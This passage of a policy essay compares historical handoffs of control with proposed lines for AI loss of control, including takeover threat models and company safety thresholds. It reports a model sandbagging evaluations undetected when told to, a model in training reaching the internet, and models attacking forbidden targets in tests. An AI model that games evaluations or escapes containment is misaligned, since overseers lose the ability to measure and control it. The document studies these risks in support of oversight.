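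The biggest difference from the historical cases is that AI could enter legislatures, courts, companies and newspapers at around the same time. In the past, people who lost control of one institution usually kept some influence over another. Congress could cut the FTC's funding, and welfare recipients could take the Australian government to court. But a judge who relies on AI to summarise evidence may be a poor check on a welfare office that relies on it to calculate debts, particularly if both use the same model. The cases are therefore a better guide to AI in a single agency or market than to AI in all of them at once.

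So far AI has spread unevenly. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how widely AI is used through its share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and their role in courts and policymaking. Researchers would need these figures for many sectors at once, because even slow change in each sector could weaken the institutions people use to correct the others.

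## Proposed lines for AI, tested on the cases

Figures on how widely organisations use AI would show where people are handing over decisions, but somebody would still have to choose the level of use at which to stop. Some writers on AI propose locating that point by finding when it becomes too late to act, others by asking who really decides, and others by grading the damage. AI companies set limits on what their models can do. We can test each approach on the historical cases because we know how they turned out.

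### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, argues that people trying to reduce the risks of AI should plan around the day when they can no longer do much about them. That day may come years before any AI system visibly rules anyone. He gives three examples:

- A company keeps a superhuman AI agent confined, but nobody knows how to give such agents safe goals. Rivals will soon release their own, and there is too little time to persuade them not to.
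- Fairly weak AI systems spread through the economy and make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
- AI persuasion tools make politics so tribal that nobody can get governments or companies to take the risk seriously.

Kokotajlo adds that influence might be lost gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on a similar moment, when the time left before people lose control becomes shorter than the time they need to solve the problem of controlling AI. If people would lose control in 2040 and a solution takes 12 years, that moment comes in 2028, even if nothing unusual happens that year. Russell says most people he talks to think the moment has passed, but nobody knows when people would lose control or how long a solution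 would take.

The FTC case shows that such a date is hard to find even with a full legal record. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the commissioners' protection from dismissal on 29 June 2026, by six votes to three. The last of those six justices joined the Court in 2020, so defenders of the protection may have had their last good chance to save it during that justice's Senate confirmation. But that date relies on hindsight, because justices sometimes surprise the people who appoint them. Two of the six voted on the same day as the ruling to keep a Federal Reserve governor in office.

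Whether Congress has passed Kokotajlo's point of no return depends on which of his descriptions we use. He describes it both as the date when it is too late to change direction and as the date when people have "significantly less influence" than before. Congress has not passed it under the first description, because a future President might sign a bill that takes powers away from the FTC, and later justices could overrule this ruling just as these justices overruled a 90-year-old precedent. Congress passed it on 29 June 2026 under the second description, because the ruling made such a bill harder to pass and so reduced Congress's influence.

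### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

*Types of Handoff to AIs*, a draft by the group behind AI 2027 (a forecast written as a story), distinguishes two kinds of handoff. After a *trust handoff*, some AI systems could seriously harm people if they chose to, so people have to rely on them not to. After a *decision handoff*, AI systems make the decisions in practice, even if a person still formally approves them.

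People can hand over trust or decisions on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI model write most of her code has handed over trust if the model could hide security flaws that she would miss. If she also accepts nearly every design choice it suggests, she has handed over decisions. On a large scale, people have handed over trust when AI systems could take over the world if they tried, and decisions when AI systems effectively steer society. The group expects people to hand over trust first. In its scenario, they do so around September 2027, and in one ending AI systems are making the most important decisions by July 2028. The group also expects powerful people to hand over trust too early and decisions too late.

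To identify a decision handoff, the draft uses the example of a child king who leaves the running of his kingdom to a vizier. The king's word is still law, but an outsider who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier's thinking and mostly ignore the king's.

This works well for central banks. From 6 May 1997, anyone forecasting British interest rates had to study the Bank of England rather than the Chancellor, though the Treasury still chose the inflation target. Turkey's central bank remained autonomous by statute, but from July 2019 a forecaster would have learned more from President Erdoğan's views on interest rates than from the governor's.

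For American mortgages, it gives a range from 1995 to 2002. Underwriters still made the decisions in 1995, but by 2002 most mortgages went through automated systems. At some point in between, the software's rating became the better guide to whether an applicant would get a loan.

To narrow the range, a historian would need to know what happened when officers and software disagreed. Suppose a bank records its officers' opinions before they see the score. Out of 1,000 applications, the officers and the score agree on 900, and the bank decides accordingly. In the other 100, it follows the score 80 times and the officer 20 times. An outsider who knows only the scores would predict 980 decisions correctly, and one who knows only the officers' opinions would predict 920. Both would be right more than 90% of the time, even though the bank follows the score in four out of five disputed cases. The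 historian could reasonably date the handoff to when the bank first followed the score in more than half of disputed cases.

This criterion is harder to apply when the vizier fears dismissal. He may then do whatever the king wants, so the outsider could predict events by studying either of them. Weingast and Moran thought the FTC behaved this way towards Congress. The outsider should also ask what would happen if the king changed his mind, which brings the criterion close to Chin and colleagues' definition of control.

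Trust is easier to check in advance. Knight Capital's staff could have asked on any day before August 2012 whether the order router could ruin the firm before anyone stopped it. It could, because nobody had connected it to the $2 million limit. The router had no intentions, but a firm can check what a system can do without knowing whether it would choose to do it.

### The objection to the handoff terms

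One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* objected that both terms describe matters of degree, and that their meaning shifts easily when people treat them as events. In the draft's mildest case of a trust handoff, many different AI systems watch one another, so people are in danger only if all the systems collude. Yet the draft also suggests this mutual watching as a way to avoid ever handing over trust. The reader pointed out that a company's employees could wreck it if they all decided to, but nobody would normally say that the shareholders had handed off trust. The reader also feared that people would start by defending the modest claim that AI systems could take over if they all coordinated, then slide into claiming that a very risky handoff is inevitable. Finally, the reader thought it unlikely that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing off trust.

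The draft had already described both handoffs as spectra, simplified to make them easier to communicate. In reply, its author denied that the terms were unfalsifiable but agreed that they should be easier to measure. The author liked the comparison with employees, but was somewhat dissatisfied with the wording and asked for alternatives. The reader suggested describing how much oversight there is, and whether one AI system holds power or many competing ones do. The author had told another reader that the distinction was worth keeping for practical reasons, because someone who promises that a "human in the loop" will make every important decision may not notice that the plan still leaves AI systems able to seize power.

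The historical cases support the objection. No lender is known to have announced that it was handing trust to a credit score. But people sometimes decide to remove a particular check, and they can record that decision even if it doesn't feel significant. Jan Bailey's 2014 email proposing to do without Robodebt's employer check is one such record. A dated list of the checks an organisation has dropped would answer much of the reader's complaint.

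Another reader asked about a president who makes every decision himself but relies on briefings written by an AI system. An outsider who studied only the president would miss how the briefings influenced his decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman was in a similar position in 2017, when he reached his own conclusion about Robodebt from what the departments chose to show him.

### Degrees of loss of control

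*Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades a loss of control by its consequences and finds that existing definitions conflict. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could already describe a coding system that wiped a company's database against instructions. The International AI Safety Report excludes that case because it requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control".

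They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four leading definitions, but only 12 concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They placed these on two scales. *Severity* reflects how many people an event affects and how badly, and *persistence* reflects how hard it is to interrupt the harm. This produced three grades:

- **Deviation** causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion. That boundary is a figure the American government used in 2011 for national-level events, adjusted for inflation.
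- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

Both scales run from 0 to 100 and use the logarithm of the damage in dollars:

score = 100 × log₁₀(damage) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $1.4 billion boundary falls at 62. Knight Capital's loss of $460 million scores 59. Robodebt scores 61, based on the roughly A$1.3 billion (US$0.9 billion) in refunds and settlements that the Australian government agreed to. Both count as deviations on this rough measure. Persistence should capture the difference between Knight's error, which lasted 45 minutes, and Robodebt, which lasted four years, but it can't here because Stix and colleagues used the same economic estimate for both scales. They say that economic damage may not be a perfect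 measure and that none of their boundaries is exact.

The scales yield no grade for the FTC, the Bank of England or credit scores, because power moved in those cases without any single harmful event. Stix and colleagues exclude gradual human disempowerment from their study, so their grades are more useful for deciding how urgently to respond to an incident than for dating a slow transfer of power.

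### Capability thresholds

AI companies' safety policies mostly draw lines based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In self-improvement, one test for Critical is whether AI, for several months, produces each new generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a model reaches Critical in any area, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

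Capability thresholds fit the past cases poorly. Robodebt's averaging formula divided a year's income by 26, so no capability test would have flagged it. The Bank of England's officials were no more capable on 7 May 1997 than two days earlier. Credit scores fit better, because Freddie Mac showed in the 1990s that its points table predicted foreclosure better than underwriters did. Lenders began deferring to scores at roughly the same time, but the finding doesn't show that they deferred.

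One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to measuring delegation. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access to sensitive assets to make sabotage plausible. This nearly describes a trust handoff, since it depends on what people have given the system as well as on its abilities.

| | British interest rates | Mortgage scoring | The FTC | Robodebt |
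|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point of no return | Not reached | No answer | No firm date, but recovery became harder on 29 June 2026 | Not reached |
| Trust handoff | 1997, subject to the Treasury's reserve power | A range, from the mid-1990s | No answer | 2015 |
| Decision handoff | 6 May 1997 | A range, 1995–2002 | No answer between the FTC and Congress | 2015 for individual debts, never for the scheme |
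| Severity and persistence | No answer | No answer | No answer | A grade but no date |
| Capability threshold | No answer | A range, in the 1990s | No answer | Never triggered |

### Anthropic's revised commitment

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with narrower promises. Anthropic will delay a model that could dramatically speed up research if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay such a model if all competitors that have one can show that they have contained the risks and Anthropic cannot yet do the same.

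Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high. More powerful models were available before longer laboratory studies ended. Second, government action had been slow. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protecting its models from the most capable state hackers.

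The last reason has some force, because if a careful company stops alone, careless ones may take the lead. But Anthropic acknowledges that it made its earlier promise regardless of what competitors did, and it changed the promise before the higher levels could bind it. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

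Anthropic kept revising its thresholds afterwards. The changelog in the July 2026 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records four updates in less than five months. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in April and July, and the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May. The April update also clarified that the company might pause in circumstances its formal promises did not cover.

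In February, a model crossed the research threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Under the July wording, AI must either be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or plausibly be responsible for doubling the observed rate of progress. Suppose models normally improve by 10 points a year on some index, and then other sources of progress shrink to 5 points while AI doing research contributes another 5. Models still improve by 10 points a year, so nobody observes a doubling. The company could depend on AI for half its progress without crossing this line. Anthropic chose this wording because it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and it admits the threshold has been hard to define.

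New Zealand's politicians also changed their inflation target more than once and published each change. But they set the target for the central bank to meet. Anthropic writes its own thresholds, judges whether its models have crossed them and revises them with its own board's approval.

### OpenAI and the first Critical model

OpenAI moved one of its lines before any model had reached it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI kept its cybersecurity threshold, and one of its models reached it in the summer of 2026.

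| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out that its unreleased model Astra is Critical, and pauses Astra work that doesn't meet new security controls |
| 18 August | It reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts a large run that it had paused |
| 1 September | It names Astra Critical and judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
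| 3 September | It releases GPT-6 Astra, with its advanced cybersecurity abilities restricted |
| 20 September | A model in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI then stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
| 18 November | It says it has held back GPT-6.1 Astra and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage |

Whether OpenAI kept its own line depends on how one reads "halt". OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for Astra work that fell short of the company's new controls, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms that some training and evaluation continued. OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards by the time it formally named Astra Critical. The 2025 wording required a halt only until OpenAI had specified such safeguards,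 so the company could plausibly claim to have complied. But it released the model 27 days after the first warning and only two days after the formal designation. The threshold made OpenAI take precautions, but it did not keep the model off the market for long. OpenAI's leaders also had the final say, since they may reject their safety advisers' recommendations.

The precautions had measurable effects. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after forbidden targets in 56% of tests and Astra in none. These are OpenAI's own results, and Astra still did not refuse 8.5% of the trick requests.

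OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that when testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra did this unprompted. But every capability threshold relies on evaluations, so a model that can lower its own score could make a line based on that score worthless.

Incidents caused the longest stops. The two-week pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and the 11-day stop reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* followed the escape on 20 September. Detection appears to have improved between the two incidents. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, monitors flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging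 Face attack, its new system raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the breach. IT之家 adds that staff can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, whereas Knight Capital had nothing comparable.

OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, concluded that the company should train its most advanced models without live internet access.

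### An early stipulated line

That last rule is a stipulated line. Some models could probably use the internet safely during training, but the rule is easy to check and doesn't require anyone to judge each model. A legislature could set a similar line for welfare offices by forbidding them to demand money until someone has confirmed what the person earned in each fortnight, which would have stopped Robodebt in 2015.

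The historical support for stipulated lines is mixed. FTC commissioners kept their protection from dismissal for 90 years. The ceilings on deposit interest remained law after they had stopped working in practice, because savers lost more under them as market rates rose. A stipulated line is most likely to hold when people continue to lose little by obeying it.

Freddie Mac's comparison of its underwriters with its software suggests the harm in stopping the handover of decisions to software too early. A rule that kept loan decisions with underwriters would have turned away about 35 more borrowers in every 100 than the 2000 software, without making lending any safer.

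The cost may still be worth paying if the harm beyond the line is permanent. Suppose a country stops five years earlier than it needed to and forgoes $100 billion a year, or $500 billion in total. If going too far would cost $20 trillion, stopping early is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of going too far by more than 2.5 percentage points. Much of the disagreement about AI is over how much stopping early would lower that chance, which cannot be estimated from the historical cases.

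People can evade such a line by leaving the forbidden method out of the proposal, as Robodebt's officials did. They can also win exemptions one at a time, as when the Fed freed large depositors from the ceilings years before small savers. Requiring consent for each exemption from someone who does not stand to gain from it would help.

### A limit on a measured quantity

Trading provides the best historical support for numerical limits, and stopping too early causes little disruption there because trading soon resumes. A pause in AI training is more disruptive, and the measurement is more expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20% to the computing costs of the work it monitors.

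For delegation, an agency could measure how often its final decision follows the software when officials had first reached a different view. It might stop and review the system if that share passed 80%. If the software were just better than the officials, the review would waste some time, and the agency could raise the limit.

However, the number is easy to manipulate. Officials who know about the limit might record fewer disagreements, and whoever defines the measure can choose a definition that keeps the number low, as the competing definitions of high-frequency trading and of corporate control suggest. Anthropic's revisions show that even a company acting openly may redefine a quantity several times as it learns what it wants to measure. An outside body could make manipulation harder by doing the measuring itself and publishing the result under more than one definition.

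### Delegation that expires

A legislature could instead make every delegation expire on a fixed date unless legislators vote to renew it. The United States did this with its first two national banks. Congress chartered the First Bank for 20 years in 1791 and declined to renew the charter in 1811. President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank in 1832, and its federal charter ended in 1836. Both banks lost their federal charters even though they were powerful and had influential defenders.

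An expiry date reverses the ratchet that Justice Gorsuch described. If a power expires, a simple majority in either chamber can end it by voting against renewal, and the President has nothing to veto. *Chadha* would not prevent this, because a chamber that rejects a renewal bill is not cancelling an official's decision.

Stopping too early can do harm here too. The government had no national bank to help it finance the War of 1812, and Congress chartered the Second Bank in 1816 partly for that reason. A welfare office whose software lapsed during a budget dispute might be unable to pay anyone.

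Renewal can also become a formality, or a way to pass something else. Carter's power to impose credit controls came from an amendment to a bill renewing the regulators' authority over deposit ceilings. AI companies' reviews have other weaknesses. Under OpenAI's new stage reviews, a model does not advance by default, but the company reviews itself. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, but its models stay in use unless somebody decides otherwise.

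A vote on renewal is a real choice only if people could manage without the system. Legislators could therefore require an organisation to work without its software for a week before each vote. The hypothetical bank with the lending software closed its training course in the first year. A test at the end of that year would have revealed the problem while most of its officers still knew how to judge a loan.
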